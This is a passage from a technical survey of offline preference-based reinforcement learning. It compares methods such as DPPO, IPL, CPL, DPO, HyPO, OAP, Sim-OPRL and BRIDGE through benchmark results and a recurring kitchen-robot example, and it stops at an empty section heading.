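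To get enough comparisons, DPPO trains a preference predictor on the human labels and uses it to label random pairs of segments from the large dataset. The predictor can be wrong, but it only labels recorded segments, so the policy can't exploit its errors by finding actions outside the dataset.

With human labels, DPPO averaged 78.8 on six running datasets, compared with 67.8 for IQL with Preference Transformer's rewards and 82.7 for IQL with true rewards. On two kitchen datasets, the averages were 51.0, 44.1 and 54.7, in the same order. Unexpectedly, DPPO beat IQL with true rewards when a robot hand had to turn a pen, averaging 75.7 to IQL's 52.6. The paper suggests that value learning works poorly with the hand's 24 motors. But the human labels for this task are unreliable, so much of DPPO's score probably comes from the recordings, as with FB-PbRL's pen scores.

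### A reward implied by the Q-function

Hejna and Sadigh's method, Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), keeps the Q-function and removes the reward model. Running the Bellman equation backwards gives the reward that a Q-value implies:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

If $Q(s,a)$ is 10, the value of the next state is 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the implied reward is $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$. IPL adds up the implied rewards in each labelled segment, puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjusts the Q-function to fit the labels.

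Comparisons don't fix the level of the rewards, so the implied rewards and the Q-values can increase together indefinitely without changing the preference loss. IPL therefore penalises the square of the implied reward on recorded steps. Without this penalty, its score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on Hopper's medium-replay data and from 59.9 to 4.9 on Walker2d's.

IPL relies on an existing offline RL algorithm to restrain the policy's choice of actions, since neither the preference loss nor the penalty does so. In the main tests this algorithm is IQL, which learns only from recorded actions.

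The results don't show much harm from having a separate reward model. With human labels, Hejna and Sadigh's own careful version of an ordinary single-step reward model averaged 87.8 on four running datasets and 79.7 on the robot arm, compared with 79.1 and 79.3 for IPL. IPL did vary less between seeds, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 points compared with 8.2. It also used a fifth fewer parameters than the single-step model and less than a tenth as many as Preference Transformer. However, IPL's implied reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it, and on some datasets performance peaked early and then fell.

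### Preferences as log-probabilities

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) removes the value functions too. It assumes that people compare clips by their advantages, measured relative to the best policy, rather than by their total rewards. Suppose the only reward is for reaching a goal, and neither of two clips reaches it. Both clips total 0, so a model based on summed rewards predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one, yet most people would prefer the clip that moves towards the goal.

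This assumption has a convenient consequence. If the best policy maximises reward plus $\alpha$ times its entropy, its advantages satisfy

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s).$$

An action with a high advantage is one that the best policy takes often. CPL can therefore write the probability of a label in terms of the policy alone:

$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(L^+-L^-)}}, \qquad L = \sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t).$$

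Contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains the policy to raise the log-probability of the preferred segment's actions relative to the other segment's. Like hindsight matching, CPL has no Bellman target, so the judge must know which actions will lead to good outcomes after the segment ends.

A finite set of labels leaves many policies tied, because there are usually far more state-action pairs than comparisons. Some of the tied policies give high probability to unrecorded actions. CPL borrows DPPO's remedy and replaces $L^-$ with $\lambda L^-$. Raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount then lowers the loss, so among tied policies CPL favours those that give recorded actions more probability. (The two methods are closer than they look. For a bell-curve policy of fixed width, $\log\pi$ falls with the squared distance between the policy's central action and the recorded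 one.)

The main test used six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and data from policies that succeeded about half the time. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks. "Dense" labels compare every pair among 2,500 segments, and "sparse" labels cover 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments. The imitation baseline first clones all the segments and then only the preferred ones.

| Method | Dense, joint states | Dense, images | Sparse, joint states | Sparse, images |
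|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 51.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 53.9 |
| IQL with a learned reward | 56.2 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| CPL | 66.6 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 65.4 |

CPL also outperformed policies cloned from the best 5% or 10% of runs, ranked by true reward, so its advantage didn't come only from selecting good runs to copy. From image inputs, it trained 1.6 times as fast as IQL with a learned reward.

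The labels suited CPL, though, because a script generated them from the advantages of a fully trained policy, and CPL assumes that people judge by advantage. The IQL baseline learned from the same labels and may also have benefited, since Hejna and colleagues argue that advantages make an especially helpful reward. The dense condition amounts to about three million comparisons, and CPL's lead was smallest in the sparse image condition. Both conditions used far more labels than the 200 a kitchen robot's owner might have.

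### Deriving DPO from a penalised objective

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the counterpart of these methods for language models. The prompt is the state, and the whole response $y$ is a single action. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which the segments are one step long and start from the same state.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, outline the derivation. For a given prompt, the aim is to maximise

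$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before preference training, and the KL divergence penalises departures from it. Now define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

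where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $\log Z$ cancels in that difference. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the DPO loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

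$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The objective in the derivation restricts the optimal policy to the support of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, since $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = 0$ implies $\pi^*(y) = 0$ for any finite reward. The loss does not impose this constraint, so the derivation does not guarantee that the trained policy avoids OOD actions.

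### A loss that depends only on a ratio

The reference probabilities are constants, so training can change the loss only through the ratio $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$. Suppose the single label ranks using the ladle above pouring, and the reference policy gives some probability to lifting the pot by its lid because it is an imperfect network. The table compares four policies at $\beta = 1$. Its last column gives the CPL loss with $\alpha = 1$ and a conservative weight of $\lambda = 0.5$.

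| Policy | Ladle (preferred) | Pour (rejected) | Lid (unrecorded) | DPO loss | CPL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| A | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.969 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

A and B have the same DPO loss because using the ladle is three times as likely as pouring in both. C has a much lower loss, even though both recorded actions have lost almost all their probability and the robot lifts the pot by its lid 97% of the time. CPL's conservative weight separates A from B, but CPL still gives C a lower loss than the reference policy because the log-probability of a rejected action can fall without limit.

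Xu and colleagues prove the general point with a similar three-response case. They compare DPO with the standard two-step approach for language models, which uses an online algorithm called PPO. PPO generates responses from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, and applies the KL penalty to them. Every solution this approach can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but DPO has further solutions that put most of their probability on a response the reference policy never gives.

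To see whether training finds such solutions, they built a task with eight prompts and eight responses to each, and labelled only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the labelled data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes about responses outside the data, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. This toy experiment shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

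*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this with a theorem that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of an uncovered response unchanged. That can't be true of every uncovered response if both recorded ones lose probability, because the total must remain 1. It also fails for a simple policy with one adjustable score per response. If the preferred response has probability 0.1, the rejected one 0.5 and an uncovered one 0.4, a DPO step that raises the first score by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.19, 0.35 and 0.46. The theorem's practical message still holds, because DPO has no direct signal to promote a good response that is missing from the comparisons.

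In tests on real language models, Xu and colleagues found that DPO was sensitive to a mismatch between the reference model and the preference data. On a safety dataset, 55.4% of DPO's responses were safe, and first fine-tuning the reference model on safe responses from that dataset raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5%. On competitive programming problems, the model solved 15.2% before preference training, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which produced many meaningless snippets. (PPO had an advantage there, since it could test its own new programs during training.)

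### How much the reference policy must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference between DPO and PPO in terms of coverage. It shows that DPO can fail even when it has learned the rewards of covered responses almost perfectly. If the best policy gives two covered responses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, cutting each by a tenth, to 0.63 and 0.27, changes the implied rewards by only about 0.01 at $\beta = 0.1$. The 10% of probability this frees can go to a response that the reference policy never gives. The KL penalty on that response is infinite, but DPO never computes it because the response isn't in the data.

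To rule this out, DPO needs *global coverage*: a finite number $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le C$$

for every response and every possible policy. Since a policy could always give the same response, the reference policy must give each response a probability of at least $1/C$. For text, $C$ is then at least the number of possible responses, which is astronomical. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is also sufficient, with an error proportional to $C$ times the square root of the average squared reward error on covered responses.

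PPO's objective needs less. If the reward model's outputs lie between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of the policy that maximises the objective can't exceed $2R/\beta$, so the reference policy has to cover only policies within that distance. The saving may be modest. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 20, which still allows a policy to settle on a response with a reference probability of two in a billion. Coverage of the best policy alone would be a much weaker requirement, and Song and colleagues doubt that a KL penalty is strong enough to make do with it. (Control over many steps has its own coverage bounds, because actions also determine which states come next.)

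HyPO trains on the recorded pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty, computed on fresh responses from the current policy, to keep the policy close to the reference. On a summarisation task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence from the reference of 49, compared with 69. HyPO still did worse than PPO.

HyPO is "online" only in the sense that it has to generate new responses. Nobody has to label them or act on them. One could likewise sample actions from a robot's policy in recorded states and compare them with a clone of the behaviour policy, without moving the robot. The remedy can therefore be used with a fixed dataset, although it can't show what those actions would lead to.

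### Later changes to the loss and the data

More recent work has tried to repair the DPO loss itself. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with DPO on 1% of a preference dataset for 100 rounds and found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses fell steadily. They attribute this to the steepness of the logarithm near zero, which gives an already unlikely rejected response more and more influence on training.

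Their Bounded-DPO replaces $\pi(y_l)$ in the loss with the mixture

$$\lambda\,\pi(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l).$$

In the soup table with $\lambda = 0.5$, this quantity can't fall below 0.225, so driving the probability of pouring to zero brings only a limited benefit. The losses become 0.69 for the reference policy, 0.39 for A, 1.59 for B and 2.14 for C, which ranks the policies correctly. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single labelled pair, the preferred response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability as long as the loss never rises during training.

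That guarantee is limited, because a policy that used the ladle 22.5% of the time, never poured, and otherwise lifted the pot by its lid would have the same loss as the reference policy. Still, this loss keeps falling as the policy becomes more likely to use the ladle, whereas DPO's loss stops falling once the probability of pouring reaches zero.

On an instruction-following test, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 with the small model and 74.3 with a larger one, against 25.3 and 72.7 for DPO. Each of these scores comes from a single run. An older remedy, which adds a cloning term for preferred responses to DPO, scored 26.0 and 73.5. Cho and colleagues found that this term needs careful weighting, because its pull stays constant while DPO's fades.

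It can be right for the probability of a preferred action to fall. In the stirring example, people preferred a speed of 0.6 to 0.2. If faster is better, a good policy should abandon both speeds for 1.0. Song and colleagues tested a similar case with 100 responses, only half of them labelled, whose rewards depended on 16 shared features. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was unlabelled, while the preferred responses lost probability. When the responses shared no features, DPO still moved probability to unlabelled ones, but with no information about which were good. The outcome depends on whether the network extrapolates correctly, and the labels aren't enough to check that.

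Changing the data may matter as much as changing the loss. Pan and colleagues show that if the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, this equals $\pi_w$, so DPO amounts to imitating the preferred responses. For a response that is neither preferred nor rejected in the data, the fraction is 0/0, so the data don't determine the response's probability. In their experiments, better preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

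A KL penalty can also be too conservative because, like distribution matching, it discourages rare good actions such as using the ladle. Xu and colleagues loosened the penalty by letting PPO's reference model slowly follow the policy. On programming problems at three levels of difficulty, this raised the share solved from 42.3% to 44.4%, from 14.6% to 18.0% and from 7.5% to 9.1%. They suggest that a fixed reference keeps the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks. However, a moving reference ties the policy less closely to the original data, which seems riskier when the reward comes from a fitted model than when it comes from running the program, as it does here.

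### A pairwise loss for ordinary offline RL

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take the pairwise idea back to tasks with known rewards. Their method, BPR, needs no human labels. In each recorded state it draws two actions from the current policy and rates each by

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\hat\pi_\beta(a|s),$$

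where $\hat\pi_\beta$ is a model of the behaviour policy. It then trains the policy by squared error so that $\log\pi(a_1|s) - \log\pi(a_2|s)$ matches the difference between the two ratings. As in DPO, the normalising constants cancel. Unlike DPO, BPR uses the size of the difference as well as its sign.

Without the behaviour term, an OOD action could get the higher rating. Suppose the ladle has a Q-value of 10 and a behaviour probability of 0.1, while lifting the pot by its lid has a mistaken Q-value of 15 and a behaviour probability of one in a million. With $\lambda = 1$, the ladle is rated 7.7 and the lid 1.2. The lid would be rated higher only if its Q-value were above about 21.5. BPR draws both actions from the policy, so its loss applies this penalty to unrecorded actions, which DPO's loss never includes.

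With the same $\lambda$ on every task, BPR averaged 91.3 on D4RL's nine running datasets and 82.8 on six mazes. ReBRAC, with settings tuned separately for each dataset, averaged 88.5 and 76.9. BPR also scored well above DPPO and OPPO on most running datasets, but unlike them, it had access to the true rewards.

A variant of the method kept the pairwise loss but estimated only the behaviour policy's values, so its Bellman targets never used actions outside the dataset. The average score fell only from 82.7 to 80.0 on the six running datasets without expert data, but from 78.0 to 29.0 on the four medium and large mazes. Estimating the values of a better policy evidently helps little on the running tasks but a great deal in the mazes, where stitching together parts of different trajectories matters.

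## Asking people about unfamiliar actions, or gathering new data

The soup logs don't show what happens when someone lifts a pot by its lid. In one possible kitchen the lid is clamped on and holds, and in another it comes off and the soup spills, but both kitchens would produce the same logs. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, make the general point that an incomplete dataset fits many environments, which can differ in what the missing actions do. A conservative rule is a way to act under this ignorance, but it can't reveal which kitchen the robot is in. Some researchers therefore try to obtain the missing knowledge, either from a judge or from new trials. (OPRIDE also asks new questions, but only about recorded trajectories.)

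### Comparing the policy's action with the recorded one

*Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action Preference Query* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Offline-with-Action-Preferences (OAP), a method that consults a judge while the policy trains. OAP asks the judge whether the recorded action $a$ or the current policy's action $\pi(s)$ is better in a recorded state $s$. The answers determine how closely the policy has to follow each recorded action, while the dataset's rewards still define the goal.

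The main version changes one symbol in TD3+BC's objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-\tilde a)^2\big],$$

where $\tilde a$ is whichever action the judge preferred. If the judge picks the recorded action, this is ordinary TD3+BC. If the judge picks the policy's action, the penalty stops pulling the policy back towards the data.

Suppose a log shows a cook stirring at speed 0.5, and the estimated value rises by 0.4 per unit of speed. With $\lambda = 1$, the best speed under this objective is $\tilde a + 0.2$, so the policy proposes 0.7. If the judge prefers 0.7, $\tilde a$ becomes 0.7 and the policy moves to 0.9. If the judge prefers 0.5, $\tilde a$ stays at 0.5 and the policy stays at 0.7, which the judge has just rejected. The rejection leaves the usual constraint in place without tightening it, and doesn't directly lower the Q-value of the rejected action.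 Approval can also move the policy too far, since the judge has said only that 0.7 is better than 0.5.

OAP uses 100,000 questions to the judge, in rounds of 10,000 spread over training. The questions cover the records where the policy's action is furthest from the recorded one. A second network then learns to predict the judge's answers, and its predictions are used for the rest of the dataset.

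The table gives average normalised D4RL scores. The middle column is for a policy trained offline and then for 100,000 steps in the simulator.

| Tasks | TD3+BC | TD3+BC with practice | OAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (12 datasets) | 56.4 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| Mazes (6 datasets) | 24.6 | 22.6 | 48.6 |
| Robot hand with a pen (2 datasets) | 70.5 | 72.9 | 87.4 |

Most of the maze gain comes from the two medium mazes, where scores rose from about 1 to 62 on one and 55 on the other. On the two large mazes, OAP scored 0 and 9. It did slightly worse than plain TD3+BC on two of the three medium-expert datasets, where the recorded actions were often already good.

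Yang and colleagues also checked whether departing from the data led to better actions. In the two tasks they examined, OAP's policy strayed further from the recorded actions than the policy that had practised, and its largest departures usually had higher true values than the actions they replaced. The practised policy made more departures that lowered the value than OAP's policy did.

The second network is essential. With the 100,000 answers alone, the running average was 50.9, worse than asking no questions. When the judge answered for every record, the average was 66.7, only slightly better than OAP's 64.9. The network had evidently learned the judge's pattern well, but it needed many answers to do so.

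Yang and colleagues prove that, with a perfect judge, the preferred actions form a better policy to imitate than the recorded actions. The proof is approximate because it assumes that replacing actions hardly changes which states the policy visits. They justify this by noting that the judge sees only a small part of the dataset, but the assumption is doubtful once the second network has supplied answers for the rest.

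### Whether a person could answer

The answers in these experiments came from the Q-function of an expert policy. For the running and robot-hand tasks, that policy had trained in the simulator for three million steps, so it had, in effect, already tried the unfamiliar actions. The results show that such answers are useful when available, but not that people can provide them.

The number of questions is one obstacle. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips, so 100,000 questions would take 83 to 139 hours at that rate.

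A more serious problem is that someone judging a single action has to predict everything that follows, whereas a clip shows at least some of what happened. A local driver can probably say which of two turns is better an hour from the destination, but hardly anyone could compare two sets of commands for the 24 motors of a robot hand. People seem most likely to be able to compare actions when they make such choices themselves, as with two drugs or two roads.

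The right answer also depends on who acts next. An expert's Q-function gives the value of each action if an expert acts afterwards. Carrying a full pot across the kitchen may be the best action for an expert but a bad one for a policy that is likely to trip. A person who imagines finishing the job personally would misjudge the action for that policy in the same way.

However, the judge doesn't have to be perfect. On two Hopper datasets, Yang and colleagues used weaker policies as judges, and even one with a normalised score below 50 helped more than practice in the simulator did. But a weak policy that has practised the task may make different mistakes from a person who has never controlled the robot.

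### Asking about simulated runs

Showing the judge a whole run, including its predicted outcome, can reduce the need for foresight. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Sim-OPRL. The method fits several models of the environment's dynamics to the recorded trajectories, and several reward models to the comparisons collected so far. For each reward model, it trains a policy in the simulated environment, with a penalty wherever the dynamics models' predictions differ. It then shows the judge two simulated runs from these policies, choosing the pair for which the reward models differ most in predicting which run the judge will prefer.

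Suppose one reward model assigns a reward of 10 to a run that uses a ladle and 4 to a run that pours, while another assigns them 2 and 6. Both assign 12 to a run that lifts the pot by its lid, but the dynamics models' predictions for that run differ so much that it receives a penalty of 15. The best policy under the first reward model uses the ladle, and the best under the second pours. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the person prefers the ladle run to the pouring run is 0.998 under the first model and 0.018 under the second. The method therefore selects these two runs for the person to compare and leaves out the lid run, because its penalty keeps it from being best under either model.

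When Sim-OPRL chooses questions, it is pessimistic about dynamics but optimistic about rewards, because it looks for runs that might turn out to be the best. When the questions run out, it becomes pessimistic about both, training the final policy on the estimated reward minus two penalties, one that grows with disagreement among the reward models and one with disagreement among the dynamics models.

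The table gives the average number of comparisons needed to score within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100. OPRL uses comparisons of recorded trajectories, while the online method uses comparisons of runs in the true environment.

| Task | OPRL | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map with five states | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Small grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
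| HalfCheetah, random data | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treatment of simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Simulated runs require fewer comparisons than recorded runs because they are close to what a good policy would do, while recorded runs may all be poor. Pace and colleagues add that hospitals may prefer to show experts synthetic patients instead of real records.

Real runs still needed fewer comparisons on four of the five tasks, because they also improve the dynamics model, which answers about simulated runs can't do. If the simulation wrongly shows the pot rising safely by its lid, a person will approve, but the approval is evidence of what the person wants, not of whether the pot can be lifted safely that way. Performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed the pessimism about dynamics in the five-state map.

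Their guarantee has the same limit. If errors in the dynamics model reduce the policy's performance by up to $\epsilon_T$, the number of comparisons needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy grows as $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. For $\epsilon = 20$, raising $\epsilon_T$ from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of comparisons. If $\epsilon_T$ reaches 20, the guarantee no longer applies, however many comparisons people make.

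### New trials close to the demonstrations

Real runs can provide data that simulated runs can't, but they risk accidents. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, limit the risk by restricting which policies may run. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, starts from expert demonstrations without rewards. It clones the expert's behavior, estimates the environment's dynamics, and excludes every policy whose runs would differ too much from the clone's.

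The measure of difference is the *Hellinger distance*, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$\sqrt{1-\sum_\tau\sqrt{p(\tau)\,q(\tau)}}.$$

The distance between two policies is 0 if their distributions over runs are identical and 1 if the distributions have no runs in common. If the clone uses the ladle 90% of the time and pours 10% of the time, a policy that does each half the time is at a distance of about 0.32 from the clone. A policy that always lifts the pot by its lid is at a distance of 1. A radius of 0.4 around the clone would allow the first policy and exclude the second.

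In each round, BRIDGE picks the two remaining policies that it is most uncertain about, runs both, and asks which run was better. The answers rule out more policies. (Language models usually train in a similar order, on demonstrations and then on comparisons of fresh responses.)

The radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as many demonstrations halve it. Macuglia and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best policy over a fixed number of rounds goes to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, so plain cloning would also be enough with unlimited demonstrations.

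The restriction protects least when the demonstrations are few or careless. In a small grid task, 10 demonstrations left 99.9% of the candidate policies in the permitted set, and 1,000 left 8%. When a fifth of the demonstrated actions were random, 1,000 demonstrations left 95%. Setting a smaller radius by hand can exclude the best policy, as happened in a test with a two-jointed robot arm.

BRIDGE had a lower total shortfall than both cloning and unrestricted preference learning in all four simulated tasks. However, the preferences were computed from the true reward. In the two continuous tasks, the candidates were copies of the cloned policy with random noise added, and choosing among ready-made candidates is much easier than finding a good policy from scratch.

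New trials can sometimes be labelled by reusing old human comparisons. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 comparisons for each of a few robot tasks, such as closing a drawer, and reused them for a new task, such as opening a door. Their method matches pairs of runs in the new task with similar pairs in the old ones and copies the labels across. A copied label counts for less if the matched pairs have conflicting labels or if the new pair resembles none of the old ones. Policies trained this way in simulation stacked cubes with a real robot arm in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for an earlier transfer method.

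PrefO2O saves people's time, but the policy still had to learn the new task by trial and error in a simulator. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may fail when the new task needs a kind of behaviour that none of the old tasks involved. For example, comparisons of drawer-closing are unlikely to help with a task that involves lids.

### A policy that keeps learning after deployment

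Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if a policy will keep interacting with the real task, offline training should prepare it to improve there. Conservative methods instead produce a finished policy, which typically responds to the same state in the same way however often it fails. The policy they propose, which they call an *adaptive policy prior*, remembers what has happened since deployment, leaves some probability on actions missing from the data, and changes its behavior when one of those actions goes badly.

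Four years earlier, Ghosh and colleagues had described a robot that must leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. An image indicates which one. A static policy that misreads the image pushes the same locked door for the rest of the run, while a policy with memory tries another. They prove that the best static policy can do far worse than the best adaptive one, even if the static policy is pessimistic.

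Both papers formalise the goal by averaging over the environments that fit the data:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M|\mathcal{D})}\big[J(\pi;M)\big],$$

where $J(\pi;M)$ is the policy's expected return in environment $M$. Suppose a known action pays 1 half the time, and an unrecorded one pays 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely to be the true figure. Over 100 turns, the known action earns 50 on average. Ten tries of the other action would almost certainly show which case holds. A policy that makes those tries and then commits earns about 90 in the good case and 46 in the bad one, for an average of 68. A pessimist who plans for the bad case never tries it.

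*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which an agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chose the recorded action. Without the penalty, the agent briefly tried the other action, which lowered its reward slightly when that action was worse and raised it a lot when that action was better.

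Without the penalties, Q-values are overestimated again on larger tasks. NEUBAY, the algorithm in the same paper, addresses this by simulating long runs in learned models of the environment. The uncertain value estimate after $H$ simulated steps is multiplied by $\gamma^H$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it keeps 95% of its size after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. The simulated rewards can be wrong too, so NEUBAY stops a run when its models disagree too much. Stopping early is still a form of caution about unfamiliar actions, but milder than a penalty.

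Across 33 benchmark datasets, NEUBAY roughly matched the leading conservative methods and set new best scores on seven. On the realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. These results are good evidence that offline RL can work without explicit penalties, but weaker evidence that adapting after deployment helped, because a policy can score well on these benchmarks without improving through interaction. Ni and colleagues (2026) themselves say that existing benchmarks rarely measure such improvement, and that work on adaptability has mostly used bandit-like problems or modified versions of existing tasks. They propose scoring policies over several successive episodes, so that what a policy learns in one can help in the next.

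They also argue against relying on ordinary online training to adapt the policy later. Their evidence comes partly from language models, where further training often shifts probability among existing behaviours and doesn't reliably find new ones. Online training may therefore never recover an action that offline training has almost eliminated.

Learning from preferences adds a difficulty because a deployed robot can observe the results of its actions but receives no reward. If a lid comes off and soup spills on the floor, the robot can learn from observation that lids come off. To judge that this is bad, it has to rely on a reward model whose training data may not include any labelled clips of spills.

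### When nobody may try the action

The examples in favour of adaptation all allow a second attempt. The robot can walk to another door, and the agent with two actions has 100 turns. In intensive care, there may be no second attempt. Pace and colleagues point out that a wrong dose or a badly timed treatment can cause severe complications or death, which rules out ordinary trial and error.

A policy that averages over possible environments can still avoid dangerous actions if it gives enough weight to the harm. Suppose an untried treatment has a 90% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 10% chance of killing the patient. If a death counts as −50, the average is 4 and the policy chooses the treatment. If a death counts as −1,000, the average is −91 and the policy doesn't choose it. The decision therefore depends on the probability and severity of an event that the records don't contain. A reward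 model can't learn how bad a death would be from comparisons of clips in which nobody dies, and several networks trained on the same records may all miss the risk. A rule that forbids unrecorded treatments requires neither number, which is a strong reason to keep it in such settings.

Ni and colleagues accept that some conservatism may still be necessary and say that adaptive policies can be risk-averse, but they object to conservatism as the default for policies that will keep learning. Where trials are forbidden, researchers can still ask experts, and a clinician could realistically make Sim-OPRL's 225 comparisons for the sepsis task. But Sim-OPRL's pessimism about dynamics steers the questions away from treatments whose effects are unclear from the records.

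## Whether the preference labels or the data restriction does the work

A policy restricted to recorded treatments may treat patients well, even though the restriction contains no information about what they want, because the recorded doctors mostly treated patients well. Similarly, a policy trained on human preference comparisons may behave well because it learned what people prefer, or just because it stayed close to recorded behaviour that was already good. A high score is consistent with both explanations, so some researchers have removed the goal from training to see how far the score falls.

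### Training with the rewards removed

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in 17 D4RL datasets with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR). AWR clones the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to high returns, much as IQL's policy step does. On Hopper's medium data, the average return was 1,152 with the true rewards, 1,193 with the constant reward and 964 with zeros, compared with 18 for a random policy. The results first appeared two years earlier, in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*.

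With zero rewards, AWR gives every recorded action the same weight, so it becomes behavioural cloning. A constant reward still carries information in Hopper, because the recordings stop when the robot falls. With a reward of 3 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, a run that ends after 100 steps has a discounted return of 190, and one that lasts 1,000 steps has a return of 300. AWR therefore favours actions that keep the robot upright, which is a large part of the task.

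The same paper also reports results for AWR trained on rewards learned from scripted comparisons, using the OPRL method. Scores in the table are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and AWR with the true reward gets 100. In the mazes, a ball has to reach a fixed target, but the data show it moving between random targets.

| Dataset | Learned reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
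| Small maze | 94 | 13 | 10 |
| Medium maze | 86 | −16 | −11 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 114 | 80 | 80 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 103 | 97 | 95 |
| Hopper, medium | 94 | 104 | 83 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 98 | 108 | 91 |

In the mazes the comparisons clearly did the work, and it took no more than 15 of them. On Hopper, a score of 94 or 98 looks like a success until one sees that a constant reward does better. The constant reward in fact beat the learned one on all five Hopper datasets. (These are averages over three seeds, so the small differences mean little.)

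Shin and colleagues conclude that reward learning matters when the data are random or come from many tasks, and that it is unnecessary when all the data come from experts. Their results are poor evidence for the claim about expert data. On HalfCheetah's expert data, AWR earned 468 with the true reward and 511 with a constant one, compared with 4,096 on the medium data, so it failed on the expert data with either reward.

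### How pessimism can replace a goal

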